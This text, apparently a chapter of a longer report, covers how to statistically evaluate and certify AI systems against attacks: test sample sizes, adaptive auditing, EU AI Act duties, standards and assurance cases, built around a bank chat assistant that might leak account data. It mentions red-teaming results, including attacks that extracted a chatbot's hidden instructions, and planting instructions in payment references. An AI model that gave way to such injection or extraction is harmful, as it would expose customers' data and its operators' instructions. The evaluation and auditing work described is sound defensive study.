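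The bank could sample attackers instead of messages, by hiring people at random from a pool of security testers and treating each person's week of attempts as one trial. The bound would then cover attackers like those in the pool, whatever they chose to send. But n would be the number of people, so if 20 testers all failed, the bank could conclude with 95% confidence only that no more than 14% of such attackers would succeed within a week.

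### The evidential ceiling

Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should change somebody's mind. Take two possibilities, one that a system does harm at a worrying rate p₁ and the other that it does so at an acceptable rate p₀. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the clean result is in each case:

Λ = [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ

The new odds of the worrying rate are the old odds multiplied by Λ. For a worrying rate of 0.1%, an alternative of 0.05% and 520 clean prompts, Λ is 0.77. Someone who began with even odds would now give the worrying rate a probability of about 44%, only slightly below the original 50%.

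Kaur's "evidential ceiling" is the largest change in the odds that one result can produce within a fixed testing budget. With a fixed set of prompts, no result is more reassuring than a completely clean run, so the likelihood ratio of a clean run sets the ceiling on reassurance. Rescoring or summarising the same replies can't raise that ceiling.

The table gives the number of clean prompts that Kaur calculates for several standards of evidence. Where the table uses odds, the acceptable rate is half the worrying rate.

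| Standard of evidence | Worrying rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of the worrying rate fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| A system at the worrying rate has under a 5% chance of a clean run | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Odds fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Which row to use depends on how serious a mistake would be. A regulator who considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, and who starts from even odds that the system is safe, should ask for the hundredfold reduction. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough for the first three standards at a harm rate of 1%, but for none of them at 0.1%. Kaur therefore rejects the view that such benchmarks are worthless, and wants developers to state which harm rates their tests were large enough to address.

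Testers need ten times as many prompts to test for a harm that is ten times rarer. With 100,000 prompts, even a run with no failures can't halve the odds that the harm occurs at the worrying rate if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms that may be rarer than this, Kaur advises looking for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

The exact boundary depends on Kaur's choice to compare a rate with half that rate, since the two are hard to tell apart. If "acceptable" instead means practically never, half as many prompts are enough, and the boundary drops to about 0.7 in 100,000. Even this lower boundary is of little help to a developer worried about a harm that occurs once in ten million replies.

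A more sensitive scoring rule can help more. The bank's testers could count every time the language model requests the wrong customer's account, even if it reveals nothing. Such requests are presumably more common than leaks, so the testers would need fewer attempts to find out whether the model makes them at a worrying rate. The bank would still need a reason to think that a model that rarely makes such requests also rarely leaks.

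The likelihood ratio also shows that one failure does not always outweigh many successes. If the choice is between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, one harmful reply in 520 is evidence for the lower rate, because the higher rate would usually have produced about five. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result is evidence for the higher rate. It multiplies the odds of that rate by 1.54, a larger change than a run with no harmful replies would make.

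### Why the attack success rate is the wrong measure of a tester

The same formula applies to skilled attackers if p₁ is the chance that an attack campaign breaks a weak system and p₀ is the chance that it breaks a strong one. The imaginary team described earlier breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones. According to Kaur, one failed campaign by this team provides as much evidence about a harm rate of 0.1% as roughly 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed set.

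Five failed campaigns by the other team, which breaks 85% of strong systems, provide slightly less evidence than one failed campaign by the first team. If a team breaks 90% of both weak and strong systems, its failure is no evidence of which kind it faced. All three teams could advertise the same 90% success rate against weak systems, and Kaur found that developers rarely report even that rate. The success rate against strong systems is harder to measure because testers need a system that everyone already agrees is strong.

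Each campaign counts as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred messages during it, revising each in light of the last reply. A second trial needs a fresh start, preferably by someone who hasn't seen the first person's notes. Kaur expects the most likely misuse of these formulas to be counting the hundred messages as a hundred trials.

### Betting against the system

Auditors rarely choose all their test cases in advance. They notice a weakness, look at it more closely, and stop when they are convinced or out of money. Ordinary significance tests aren't valid when used this way. An auditor who recalculates one after every case and stops as soon as the result looks significant will eventually "find" a fault in a sound system.

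Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, propose a method that remains valid however the auditor chooses what to examine and when to stop. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a set share of use, 5% in their experiments, and on which the system's average score is below a threshold. They then set two opposed hypotheses against each other:

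- The model's null hypothesis is that no failure mode exists. If the auditor rejects it, the system is not robust.
- The auditor's null hypothesis is that, within a budget of m cases, the auditor's search will settle on groups where the system scores below the threshold. If the auditor rejects this, the system has passed this particular audit.

The auditor tests the hypothesis that the system meets the accuracy threshold by betting against it. Suppose the threshold is 85% and the auditor suspects that the system gets only 60% of chemistry questions right. The auditor starts with an imaginary £1 and draws a chemistry question at random. A wrong answer multiplies the money by 0.40/0.15, or about 2.7, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.60/0.85, or about 0.7. If the true accuracy is exactly 85%, the average multiplier is 1 and the bet is fair. If the accuracy is higher, the auditor loses on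 average.

The auditor can use everything learned so far to pick the next group, because no sequence of fair or losing bets makes money on average. Ville's inequality shows that such bets have at most a 5% chance of ever turning £1 into £20. An auditor who reaches £20 can therefore stop at once and report a failure mode. In the chemistry example, four wrong answers in a row would turn £1 into about £51.

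Passing a system takes longer than failing one. The auditor first uses the budget of m cases to look for faults, then bets that the system will answer correctly and wins money when it does. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do better than chance at declaring a pass before the budget runs out, because any earlier verdict would depend on what the auditor might still find.

Passing an audit is evidence that the whole system is robust only if the auditor is sure to end up at a failure mode whenever one exists. Zhou and colleagues show that the two hypotheses become exact opposites under this condition as the budget grows. Some search strategies meet this condition in the long run, for example by continuing to explore while they learn, but an audit of a few hundred cases may end well before then.

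The first experiment used 448 difficult science questions and simulated the answers of systems with known weaknesses. In the most severe case, accuracy was between 25% and 40% on chemistry but at least 85% on biology and physics. An automated auditor that wasn't given the questions' subjects trained small neural networks on the results so far and used them to choose the next question. It found the weakness much more often than auditors that fixed their sampling plan in advance. An auditor told where the weakness was could prove it in 15 to 25 questions.

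The auditors with fixed plans often passed the faulty systems. These passes were correct only in that those audits weren't going to find the fault, but a buyer could easily mistake them for proof of robustness. When the simulated system had no failure mode, the method usually passed it, and needed more cases to do so when the auditor was better.

The second experiment tested a real language-model system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and drug use, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. With a threshold of 83%, the adaptive auditor concentrated on the weak categories without being told which they were. A third experiment, on bird photographs with simulated accuracy, gave similar results. All the auditors were automated, and none of the experiments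 involved anyone trying to cause a failure.

The bank could use this method to expose a bad assistant quickly, but passing a good one would still take many tests. If the threshold is 99.9% safe replies, the largest possible bet on a pass multiplies the money by only 1/0.999 for each safe reply. Turning £1 into £20 then takes 2,995 safe replies, the same number the simple bound requires, and these tests come after those budgeted for finding faults. The method also requires the auditor to draw cases at random from the chosen group, but an attacker writes a message deliberately, and the one wording that works may account for far less than 5% of use.

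### A certificate with a number on it

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want regulators to certify AI systems against a stated probability of failure. A public authority first decides what failure rate is acceptable and which disturbances the system must withstand, and the developer then shows by sampling that the system meets the limit. This would stop developers from choosing the threshold after seeing the results, and anyone with access to the system could repeat the test.

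The measurement uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA takes one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many randomly disturbed copies. For each copy, it records the classifier's highest confidence in any wrong category. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution and transforms them if they don't. It then uses the fitted curve to calculate how often a score would be high enough to cause an error. gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of inputs from one category, averages the results, and adds a margin of error.

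RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the exact answer on small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, where researchers could calculate it. With language models and random typing errors, the scores often failed the check for a normal distribution, even after transformation. The estimates in one comparison were still within 0.2 percentage points of the true value, but Levy and Perl accept that the formal guarantee no longer holds. They suggest redefining the disturbance in such cases, for instance by testing with synonyms instead of typing errors. That may restore the guarantee, but it would not cover the typing errors that customers will still make.

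Their worked example is a car's automatic braking system with a limit of one failure in a billion hours. They describe the steps but don't report any measurements. gRoMA calculates its margin of error using Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of scores between 0 and 1. Shrinking that margin to one in a billion with 99% confidence requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ sampled images, which would take more than 70,000 years at a million images a second.

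RoMA needs far fewer samples for each image because it extrapolates from a curve instead of counting errors. But in a normal distribution, a one-in-a-billion probability corresponds to a point six standard deviations from the mean. Nearly all of a thousand samples will lie within about three and a half, so a good fit there gives little assurance about the curve at six. Accuracy to within 1% is also too coarse to support a claim about a ten-millionth of a per cent.

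The certificate would also leave out much that a buyer might expect it to cover. gRoMA samples only images that the classifier gets right when they are undisturbed, so pedestrians it misses in clear weather don't count. Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks and acknowledge that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, so an unsafe system could be certified. The two-stage procedure could still work well with a modest threshold and a simpler test. The bank's threshold of 1 in 1,000, measured by counting leaks, would suit it better than one in a billion.

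### One failure in a billion hours

The limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours comes from aviation, and more than thirty years ago engineers were already arguing about whether anyone could demonstrate it. The limit isn't absurd, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*.

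They considered a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing, and an observer who knows nothing else about it. The observer's probability that it will run for a further t hours without failing is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. To conclude that it has an even chance of lasting another billion hours, an observer must first watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

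Butler and Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a limit of one failure per billion ten-hour flights, which implies an average of ten billion hours between failures. Observing a single failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

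The problem remains when testers find and fix faults along the way. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In test data from a military-style command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that after 40 failures, testing had taken 22 times as long as the average time between failures it had achieved. After 130 failures, it had taken 70 times as long. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so it is risky to count failure-free hours from before the repair. A bank that retrains its assistant after every successful attack has the same difficulty.

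Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs and that testers can run much faster than real time. Chat assistants partly qualify, because the bank can run many copies at once. At a million automated attempts a day, the three million clean attempts needed for a claim of 1 in a million would take three days. A claim of 1 in a billion would take about eight years. Inventing enough attacks that really differ may be a bigger obstacle than the computing.

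### What can prior evidence add?

Assessors always know something about a real system before they test it. They may know that its design is simple, that its developers have a good record, or that earlier versions ran for years without trouble. This knowledge can reduce the testing needed, by an amount that is simple to calculate.

Suppose the bank's lookup function takes the customer's identity from the login, and an assessor who has read the code is 90% sure that no message can get round it. Suppose also that, if the assessor is wrong, the assistant leaks in 1 out of 1,000 attempts. About 750 attempts without a leak would raise the assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%. An assessor who began at 50% would need about 2,940 to reach 95%, so reading the code has saved roughly three-quarters of the testing.

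For a leak rate of one in a billion, the same reduction takes the number of attempts from about 2.9 billion to 750 million. An assessor who started at 99% confidence would need no tests to pass 95%, but the conclusion would then rest entirely on prior opinion. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about running time. An assessor who can test a system for only a thousand hours, and wants to show that it has an even chance of running a million hours without failure, must practically believe this from the start.

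Littlewood and Strigini doubted that evidence about design and process could justify very strong beliefs about a system's reliability. If a development method has succeeded on all of its n previous projects, and the observer knew nothing beforehand about its success rate, the probability that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, assuming the new project is like the old ones. A mathematical proof applies to a description of the system, which may not match the system in use. Two programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining such evidence with a long test without failures strengthens the case, but not dramatically.

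Their conclusion is about what people can demonstrate before a system is in use. Some complex systems have been that reliable. The American telephone network's switches, for example, reportedly had no more than three minutes' downtime a year for a long period, but engineers knew this from the records of very many switches in use.

Later work has found a design that makes better use of prior evidence. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains how a system's structure can lead to a simple formula for the assessor's probability of a dangerous failure. Littlewood and Rushby studied systems in which a complex component works alongside one simple enough that it may contain no faults. To calculate this probability, the assessor multiplies the complex component's failure rate by the probability that the simple one is faulty.

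For the bank, the language model is the complex component and the login check is the simple one. Suppose testing shows that attackers mislead the model in at most 1 in 1,000 attempts, and the assessor sees a 1 in 100 chance that the check is faulty. The probability of a leak is then at most 1 in 100,000 per attempt, and supporting that figure doesn't require 300,000 clean attempts. The figure is the assessor's probability rather than an observable leak rate, because either the check is sound and nothing leaks, or it is faulty and the assistant may leak in up to 1 in 1,000 attempts.

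The multiplication also assumes that the assessor's doubts about the two components have separate causes. If the bank's developers forgot about joint accounts, for example, they may have given the model the wrong instructions and written the same mistake into the check.

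## What do laws and standards require?

The bank chose its own limit of 1 leak in 1,000 attempts, and its testers chose how to check it. Legislators could make both choices for every bank, but the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, the first comprehensive law on AI, mostly leaves them to companies. The Act requires companies to test certain systems and keep records, but it doesn't set a maximum failure rate.

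### An "appropriate" level of robustness

The Act's main technical requirements apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are parts of products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Others have a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, policing or judging whether somebody can repay a loan. The bank's assistant only answers questions about accounts, so it is probably not high-risk. It would become high-risk if the bank also used it to assess loan applicants.

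According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout its lifecycle. It must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and resilient to outsiders who try to exploit its weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers (the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name) must guard against attacks such as tampering with the training data or with ready-made components used in training, adversarial examples, and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't name malicious instructions to a chat assistant, but they presumably count as inputs "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

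Article 15 sets no thresholds and doesn't specify how much accuracy a provider should give up for resilience. It requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

Other parts of the Act do require tests and numbers. Article 9 requires providers to test a high-risk system before selling it, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must give the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system. The technical documentation must include dated and signed test reports. A provider therefore can't lawfully pick its threshold after seeing the results, which was one of Levy and Perl's worries. But it can pick a low threshold if it is prepared to defend it to a regulator as appropriate.

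The Act also uses "robustness" more narrowly than most researchers do. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) concludes that the Act's robustness requirement covers accidental causes of failure, while its cybersecurity requirement covers deliberate ones. A provider could therefore claim to meet the robustness requirement after testing its system on blurred images, without testing it against deliberate attacks. A buyer who wants to know whether the system can withstand attacks has to ask about cybersecurity as well.

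Nolte and colleagues find that this division fits badly with the EU's earlier Cybersecurity Act, which counts accidents as cyber threats too. The mismatch matters in practice because a certificate under the earlier law can show that a system meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirement. They also note that the article applies to the whole system, not only its model, and that it doesn't define "lifecycle" or "consistent" performance.

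### Who checks a high-risk system

Most providers of Annex III systems assess their own compliance. Under the original text on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a company that sells recruitment or credit-scoring software follows a procedure called internal control, in which it reviews its own quality management system and technical documentation without an outside body.

The rules are stricter for biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces at a distance. A provider may use internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or substitute specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. Harmonised standards are European standards, and products that meet them are presumed to comply with the law. AI in regulated products follows the procedure that already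 applies to the product, so a notified body that assesses a medical device also assesses its AI.

The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other Annex III uses. In doing so, it must consider how well internal control has prevented harm and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work. The 2026 amendments discussed below changed Article 43, but some high-risk systems still needed outside assessment to enter the market in October 2026, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*.

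Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, a notified body first examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, with access to the training and test data where relevant. It can ask the provider for more evidence or more tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, the body must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate. It gets access to the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after every other reasonable way of checking has failed.

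This gives the notified body more power than the certifier in the breast implant scandal thought it needed to use. A sceptical assessor can insist on tests, but one who is satisfied with the provider's test report can issue the certificate without attacking the system. Because of the order of steps, assessors will also rarely have the white-box access that Carlini and colleagues recommend for testing a defence. Annex VII requires periodic audits after certification, and the notified body may run more tests during them. Unlike the EU's medical device rules, it doesn't require unannounced visits.

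### When the duties apply

As of December 2026, none of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. In July the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), the main reason was that the harmonised standards weren't ready, so companies would have had to show compliance without knowing what it involved.

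Many systems will be exempt for longer. According to the law firm Cooley, a provider that lawfully sells a type of system before the relevant date can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A bank that launches a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design might never have to show that the system is appropriately robust, at least under this law. But systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of August 2030, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

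### Adversarial testing of the largest models

The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose AI models, which include the large language models behind most chat assistants. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce them since August 2026.

The AI Act's strictest obligations for general-purpose models apply to those with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's page *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a model is presumed to be in this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of total computation, though the Commission is reviewing the figure. Article 55, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires providers to evaluate these models with standardised methods that reflect the state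 of the art, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to find and reduce systemic risks. Article 55 is much more specific than Article 15 about how a provider must look for failures, but neither article specifies how many failures are acceptable.

Until a harmonised standard exists, providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Companies that sign it commit to evaluating these models, with methods that include red teaming, and in most cases to bringing in independent evaluators. They also commit to stating in advance what level of risk they will accept. Here too the developer proposes the level, although the AI Office can challenge it.

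Article 55 gives the bank only limited help. If the supplier's model falls under it, the supplier must look for systemic risks, which are dangers on the scale of help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. Showing one customer another's account balance is not a systemic risk, and the supplier can't test a lookup function that the bank wrote.

### The standards that were supposed to fill the gap

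EU product laws usually set general requirements and leave the details to standards bodies. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act by April 2025, including standards on robustness and cybersecurity. Tamponi and colleagues reported that by late 2025 the bodies hoped to finish in early 2026. They had still not produced the key standards when the Omnibus passed in summer 2026. Their plans included a framework covering robustness and other aspects of trustworthiness, and specifications for models that process images and language.

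The existing international series on robustness, ISO/IEC 24029, deals only with neural networks. Part 1 is a technical report that sorts assessment methods into statistical ones, which measure how far performance drops, formal ones, which give proofs, and empirical ones, which depend on experiment and expert judgement. CEN and CENELEC have adopted it, but it is an overview and has no pass/fail criteria for an assessor to apply. Part 2 describes how to use formal methods and had not become a European standard by late 2025. Part 3, then still in preparation, is meant to cover methods for assessing robustness to attacks and to shifted data. It could help the bank more than the other two parts if it is specific enough.

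National authorities have begun to publish guidance. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has a guide on robustness that expands on Article 15. According to a summary on Mondaq, the provider sets robustness objectives and metrics, designs experiments to test them, runs the experiments and records every output, interprets the results, and decides whether the system meets the objectives. The tests should run on hardware like that of the deployed system. The system should shut down automatically if the people responsible don't respond to a failure alert in time. This is a sensible description of how to test, and it is closer to how engineers work than anything in Article 15. The guide calls for a process and a test, but the provider still sets the required level of robustness and judges whether its own system meets it.

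Some of the law's requirements can be lost when people turn it into a checklist. *Article 15*, a guide from the Fraunhofer institute FOKUS, includes a yes/no item on whether robustness test reports for difficult or imperfect conditions have been completed and recorded. A provider can truthfully answer yes even if the report shows that the system failed badly.

### General standards or specialised ones?

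Tamponi and colleagues argue that even finished standards will leave too much to providers' discretion if they apply to every kind of AI system, because robustness depends on the use, the data and the model. A standard that covers both credit scoring and tumour detection can hardly specify which disturbances to test or how large a drop in performance to tolerate. It can only require providers to choose suitable tests, and a provider with a weak system has an obvious incentive to choose easy ones.

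They find the EU's instructions hard to reconcile. The Commission's research centre has asked for a small number of general requirements, with sector-specific rules only where strictly necessary, but it also expects the general requirements to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" to apply in specific cases. The formal request to CEN and CENELEC seems more realistic to them. It allows sector-specific specifications and, where the standards can't cover every purpose, calls for at least a range of technical options with guidance on how to apply them.

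Tamponi and colleagues propose to build in layers:

- General standards would define the shared terms and principles and the minimum evidence that every provider must produce.
- Standards for each domain, such as health care, would list the disturbances that matter there, with their causes and possible remedies.
- The standards bodies would maintain a repository of recommended tests, benchmarks and supervised trial environments, and update it more often than they can revise a standard.

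Providers could propose new methods for the repository and report how well existing ones had worked. Their contributions would serve only as information until the standards bodies adopted them. This safeguard seems necessary because the companies with the most experience of a test also benefit most if it is easy to pass.

The case for general standards is good, and Tamponi and colleagues accept part of it. General standards are more efficient to write and maintain. A company that sells one language model to banks, hospitals and schools would rather not prove its robustness separately for each sector, in different terms. If standards were only written for specific domains, new uses of AI would have no standard until somebody wrote one for their domain. CEN and CENELEC are also well behind schedule with the general standards, and asking for a dozen more might delay everything.

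The layered proposal answers most of this because it keeps a general standard as its base. For the bank, that standard could require anyone who makes a claim about attacks to state the threat model, the number of attempts and the threshold for passing. These requirements make sense for a hospital too. A finance standard could then set a maximum leak rate and require testers to plant instructions in payment references. Agreeing on that rate is the hard part, although the narrower scope makes it easier.

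Germany's Federal Office for Information Security has published a catalogue of almost 100 test criteria for AI systems in finance, covering ten areas that include security and robustness. The consultancy d-fine describes it in *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*. A bank can reasonably expect such a list to fit it better than one written for farms and hospitals as well. However, the catalogue is not a harmonised standard, so meeting its criteria creates no presumption that the bank complies with the Act.

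### Turning "appropriate" into a number

Until a regulator or standards body supplies a figure, someone has to derive one. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, propose a rule that a program can check before each release of a system. It uses the pass rate, the share of attacks in a test suite that the system withstands:

threshold = max(floor, claimed level − tolerated loss)

The claimed level comes from the provider's technical documentation. The tolerated loss is the largest drop from that level that the provider declares acceptable. The floor comes from the state of the art in the domain. Paul and Nandy suggest using a published benchmark for this, or a harmonised standard once one exists.

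For example, if the floor is 0.85, the claimed level is 0.92 and the tolerated loss is 0.03, the claim minus the loss is 0.89. This is above the floor, so the threshold is 0.89. A system that withstands 180 out of 200 attacks scores 0.90 and passes.

The rule still requires judgement about what is "appropriate", and Paul and Nandy don't claim otherwise. Its advantage is that the program records all three inputs with their sources, so an assessor can dispute a particular figure, which isn't possible when the assessor is told only that robustness was "appropriate".

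The provider, however, sets two of the three inputs. If it lowers its claim from 0.92 to 0.87, the threshold falls to the floor of 0.85, which makes the test easier. Tolerating a larger loss has the same effect. Only the floor limits this, and if the provider also picks the benchmark behind the floor, it controls the whole calculation. HELM, Paul and Nandy's example benchmark, mainly measures robustness to changes such as typing errors, so a floor taken from it would be a poor guide to how many deliberate attacks a system should withstand. The rule will work much better once someone other than the provider sets the floor and names the attacks.

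It also doesn't account for chance. Even if the attacks are a fair random sample, a result of 180 out of 200 is compatible with a true pass rate between about 85% and 94%. A threshold of 0.89 also permits 11 successful attacks in 100, while the bank wants no more than 1 in 1,000.

Paul and Nandy tried their program, which checks 43 criteria, on two company systems. One was a chatbot that gives advice in a regulated field. Of 200 attacks on it, 23% extracted its hidden instructions and 8% obtained advice it was supposed to refuse. Paul and Nandy report that both results failed the threshold, but don't give its value. The threshold must have been above 0.92 for an 8% attack success rate to fail, so that result would have passed the illustrative threshold of 0.89.

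For this chatbot, the program found the same eight problems as a manual audit by lawyers and engineers, with 18 hours of work instead of 72. That reduction would be useful if it held for other systems, but two systems are a small sample. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that they judged the problems to be failures by their own reading of the Act, and that the robustness check depends on the quality of the attacks in the suite.

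### The United States

American instruments mostly call for processes, and several are voluntary. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, recommends that organisations evaluate and document how secure and resilient their systems are. The framework sets no pass mark and, as Paul and Nandy observe, leaves the technical means open by design. NIST's report by Vassilev and colleagues classifies attacks in detail, which helps testers write a threat model but doesn't oblige them to test anything.

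State legislators have shown more interest in auditors. Illinois's SB 315 calls for annual independent audits. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have the state designate private bodies to certify AI systems. AB 1405, a California bill from the same year, would create a public register of AI auditors. A register can help buyers find an auditor or report a bad one, but it doesn't specify what the auditor should examine.

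An auditor who only has to check whether a developer followed its own published safety plan can report full compliance even if the plan's test attacks were weak. The report would be more informative if the auditor also had to judge the strength of those attacks or had the right to run others.

In September 2026 six large technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce it. The commitments appear to concern how a company governs itself, and an auditor could review all of them without attacking a model.

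### Schemes that use both methods

Some certification schemes combine document checks with tests. *AI Assessment in Practice* (Forster, Schilling and colleagues) describes one that researchers developed with CertX, a Swiss certification company. The developers drew on 38 laws, standards and guidance documents to write objectives, and gave each objective one or more means of compliance. These means are processes that the applicant must have, documents, and technical methods to apply to the system. The current version has 139 objectives and 260 means of compliance, of which 105 concern reliability and 17 security.

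The researchers also reviewed 95 technical methods and chose 50 to try out, partly based on how long they took to run and how much computing they needed. The scheme assesses reliability separately on ordinary inputs with small disturbances, on harder inputs that include larger disturbances and attacks, and on inputs from outside the system's intended domain. A program can rerun the tests whenever developers change the code or data. The researchers tried the workflow on a system that classifies skin lesions and one that detects vehicles on building sites.

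Linking each objective to a method largely answers the complaint that checklists don't require anyone to run the system. But the scheme shares a weakness with the Act, because the applicant proposes the standard it will have to meet. One objective requires the applicant to define performance metrics, state the expected performance and justify the choice of metrics. Forster and colleagues also say that large language models will need new requirements and methods, which limits what the scheme can currently offer the bank.

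Singapore's AI Verify, a voluntary framework and software toolkit that the government launched in 2022, has a similar mixture. A company answers questions about its processes and cites supporting documents. The software then tests the model for fairness, explainability and robustness. AI Verify sets no pass mark, so a buyer who reads its report has to decide whether the model's results are good enough. The original toolkit was for models that make predictions from tables or images, and Singapore later released a separate tool, Project Moonshot, for language models.

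The British Standards Institution (BSI) has kept the two kinds of evidence apart. In October 2026 it announced three schemes, which Biometric Update describes:

| Scheme | What BSI examines | What the customer receives |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk biometric systems | Documentation and quality management under Annex VII, and the model and data where applicable | Preparation for the formal assessment, until BSI becomes a notified body |
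| Language model applications | Performance of the finished application in tests | An independent evaluation of the results |
| Risk management for one product | How the company identifies and controls the product's risks, based on the NIST framework and an ISO/IEC standard | A certificate, a technical report and a BSI mark |

The scheme for language model applications looks like the best match for the bank's assistant, because BSI tests the finished application with the customer's own data, instructions and safeguards. However, Biometric Update's list of the qualities it assesses includes correctness, factual consistency, relevance, toxicity and the quality of summaries, but not resistance to attack. The product certificate could show that the bank has identified leaks as a risk and assigned someone to control it. Before paying for either assessment, the bank should ask BSI whether the work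 includes attacking the assistant.

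## How does an assurance case combine audits and tests?

A bank that bought BSI's schemes for risk management and for language model applications would receive a certificate covering its processes and an evaluation of its assistant. The bank would still have to work out what the two together show about leaks. It can set out that reasoning in an assurance case so that others can challenge it.

Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, and AI companies have begun to take up the idea. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes safety cases to justify releasing models that people could misuse.

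### The parts of the argument

Suppose the bank has just fixed the problem of the three former contractors who could still edit its assistant's instructions, and wants to show that the fix worked. Its top claim is that only people it currently authorises can edit the instructions. The context defines which instructions the claim covers and who counts as authorised. The strategy is the bank's method of supporting the claim, which here is to check every way of changing the instructions.

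Each way gives rise to a sub-claim, such as that no former worker has a working account, or that nobody can change the file except through the editing tool. The evidence goes below the sub-claims, such as a comparison of the account list with the staff records, and a log of failed attempts to use the contractors' old passwords. The bank also relies on an assumption, which is a statement it does not support. It assumes that the staff records include everyone who has left.

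A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of an assurance case. If agency workers never appear in the staff records, the assumption is false, and the bank needs the agency's own list. A defeater can also concern the evidence (the tester may have mistyped the old passwords) or a step in the reasoning. For example, a contractor may know a colleague's password, so closing the contractor's own account doesn't keep them out.

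*OntoGSN* (Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues, 2025) puts the rules of Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a common way of presenting assurance cases, into a form that a program can apply. A defeater can mark part of a case as "in doubt", which prompts the author to check it, or as "defeated", which requires the author to revise everything connected to it. If an assumption is invalid, every claim that depends on it automatically becomes invalid too. Validity doesn't spread in this way, because a claim needs more than a valid assumption to be true.

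GSN presents the argument as a diagram in which claims are called goals and references to evidence are called solutions. The third version of the Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) added a way to draw counter-arguments. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* describes a simpler notation with only the three elements in its name, and writers can leave out the argument where the link between a claim and its support is obvious. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* treats claim trees, which are similar to CAE, as a simplified version of GSN. The bank's choice of notation matters much less than the claims, arguments and evidence it records.

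### What AMLAS adds for machine learning

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), gives engineers a process and a set of argument templates for deciding what to claim about a trained model, which a general notation does not provide. The process has six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements for the model, managing data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, engineers fill in a template with the evidence they have produced. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to the pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system and counts 34 pieces of evidence in the full process.

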